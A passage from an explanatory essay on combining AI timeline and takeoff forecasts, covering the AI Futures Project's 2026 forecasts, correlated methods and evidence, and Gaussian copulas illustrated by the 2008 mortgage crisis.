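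Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, used a method that avoids much of this problem. He reweighted the existing runs so that their dates matched his own view, and each run kept its takeoff speed. To allow for AI improving chip production, he then gave each run a randomly chosen maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum. A quarter of the time, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for delays that aren't in the model. The result is still partly guesswork, but every adjusted run has both a date and a takeoff speed.

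#### What the forecasts assume

Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It had moved again by August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| August 2026 forecast of full coding automation | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
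| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters share a model and most of their evidence, but their 90th percentiles are up to 40 years apart. Much of each forecast therefore depends on the forecaster's judgment about the parameters and about what the model leaves out.

The August update also clarified that the forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The forecasters had not been consistent about this before, so some of the apparent shift in their forecasts since December may come from a change in what they were forecasting. Their November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

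These two assumptions can give different probabilities, even though they sound alike. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the technology would allow AI to replace the best researchers in 2027. In that case, governments or labs slow development with probability 0.5, because they anticipate the replacement. Otherwise, they slow it with probability 0.1.

```
If nobody were to slow development:      0.6
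Given that nobody does slow it:          0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36) = 0.45
Feasible, and nobody slows it:           0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
```

The second number is lower than the first because the absence of a slowdown is evidence that progress has been less alarming. Multiplying the 0.6 by the overall probability of no slowdown, 0.66, gives about 0.40 instead of 0.30. To use these forecasts in a tree, a forecaster should treat the speed that the technology allows and the slowdown as separate factors, with an arrow from the speed to the slowdown. If the slowdown would work by limiting chips, the tree also needs an arrow from the slowdown to computing power.

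#### Three methods that agreed

The August update made three estimates of the date of full coding automation, each by extrapolating a different trend: the length of software tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues called "a somewhat encouraging sign" that the forecasts were robust.

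The three methods were far from independent. Each estimates how much effective compute AI needs to automate coding, and the same model then calculates when AI will have that much. If the model's path for compute is wrong, all three dates are wrong in the same direction. Halstead said in August that the project had not updated its compute projections since December, although he now expected more investment. The same three people also chose the parameters. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledged that their existing views might have biased them. If the errors of the three methods had a correlation of 0.8, the methods would be worth 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent methods under the formula for effective observations.

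Inputs within one method can also share a source. The simplest version of the speed-up method uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months, and that coding is fully automated at a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months would bring this date forward by about six months, and a present speed-up of four would bring it forward by about eight. Both of these alternative estimates come from surveys of Anthropic's staff, so both would be wrong if the staff exaggerate, and exaggerate more each year.

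The agreement between the methods offered little protection against METR's November estimate, to which even Kokotajlo's forecast had given a probability below 4%.

#### Updating the whole model

In November, Lifland and colleagues kept the model's parameters but discarded the runs that didn't match METR's estimate that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In the remaining runs, the median date for AI that can replace the best human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions moved somewhat later, because this implied that the speed-up was growing more slowly than in most of the remaining runs.

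Filtering a simulation's runs works like applying Bayes' rule to the tree after the news about the factory. It updates every shared parameter at once, so the evidence affects both arrival dates and takeoff speeds. But it can't fix a model with the wrong structure. Suppose someone was 90% sure that the model was sound, and gave the observation a probability of 0.04 if the model was sound and 0.3 if it wasn't. After the observation, they should be only 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.030), or about 55%, sure. Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

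They also tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Several of these forecasts have their own shared cause, because they depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's report about it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which withheld evidence it called proprietary. If METR's estimate is too high, several of the forecasts will be too early.

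Other writers disagree about how much the evidence should have changed forecasts. thezvi thinks that many people were belatedly correcting for things Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported, so some of the "new" evidence was old. Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks share a bias, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than these forecasts implied. The November forecasts deserve serious weight, but a tree should include one branch in which METR's estimate holds and another in which it is too high.

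### Copulas and the mortgage crisis

A forecaster who has separate forecasts but no model to connect them can use a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into one joint distribution without changing any of them. The best-known version, the Gaussian copula, converts each outcome to a position on a bell curve and sets the correlation between those positions.

Suppose one team gives AI a 0.5 probability of automating coding by 2029, and another gives takeoff a 0.3 probability of lasting less than a year. If the two are independent, the probability of both is 0.15. A Gaussian copula gives 0.22 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.08 with a correlation of −0.5. Kokotajlo's question about whether early dates go with fast takeoffs is therefore about the sign of the correlation, which here changes the joint probability almost threefold.

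A copula is quick and needs few extra numbers, but it can badly underestimate how often bad outcomes occur together. In the years before 2008, banks pooled thousands of American mortgages and sold securities backed by the payments. The safest securities lost money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted. Many analysts estimated that risk with a Gaussian copula, which David Li had proposed for loan defaults in 2000. Much of their data came from years when house prices were rising.

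A hypothetical pool of mortgages shows two ways this can fail. Each mortgage has a 5% overall probability of default, and the safest security backed by the pool loses money if more than 30% of the mortgages default. There is a 2% chance that house prices crash, in which case 40% of borrowers default. Without a crash, about 4.3% default, independently of one another.

| Method | Probability that more than 30% default |
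|---|---|
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.05 | About 1 in 5 million |
| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.185 | 0.3% |
| True probability | 2% |

An analyst who studied only years without a crash would find no correlation, so even assuming 0.05 would look cautious. The second row uses the correlation that gives the right probability, 0.5%, for any two mortgages defaulting together. It still makes the loss about six times too unlikely. A Gaussian copula spreads the dependence over good and bad years, but nearly all of it comes from the crash, so adjusting the correlation between pairs doesn't fix the error.

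When house prices fell across the United States, defaults rose nearly everywhere. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated highest in 2006. The copula was only part of the problem. Lenders had also made many bad loans, and the agencies had underestimated the risk of individual loans.

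In a takeoff tree, the loss of Taiwan's chip factories could be the equivalent of the crash. Forecasters have seen AI progress only while compute was growing quickly, so they have no data on how closely the branches would move together if that growth stopped. Copulas with thicker tails allow for more joint extremes, but the forecaster still has to guess how thick the tails should be. It is usually better to name the bad state and give it a probability, as the tree does with scarce compute. The forecaster can then update the tree on news about chips, which a correlation alone doesn't allow.

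If she can't defend any assumption about how the events are connected, she can publish only bounds, such as the earlier 0.16 to 0.26 for all three events. Bounds are also useful for checking the other methods. The new estimate of 0.241 lies inside that range, but the range is based on P(B|A) = 0.50, so she has to recalculate the range before relying on the comparison.

If there is a single shared cause and only a few events, putting the cause at the tree's first fork is enough. A network is better when there are several causes or when the tree has to inform policy, and a simulation is better when dates and speeds matter. A copula makes most sense as a stopgap for combining other people's forecasts.

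### Questions for a published tree

- Which causes could change several branches at once, and does the tree show them?
- What happens to each branch if compute is scarce?
- Does the tree include AI's effect on the supply of chips, or does it keep that supply on a fixed path?
- Do the forecasts assume that nobody slows AI development, and how likely is that?
- Which numbers did the forecasters adjust by hand, and did they adjust dates and takeoff speeds together?
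- If several methods agree, do they share data, formulas or authors?
- Which input, moved within its reasonable range, would change the decision?
- How did the forecasters' earlier estimates change when new evidence arrived, and did they explain why?
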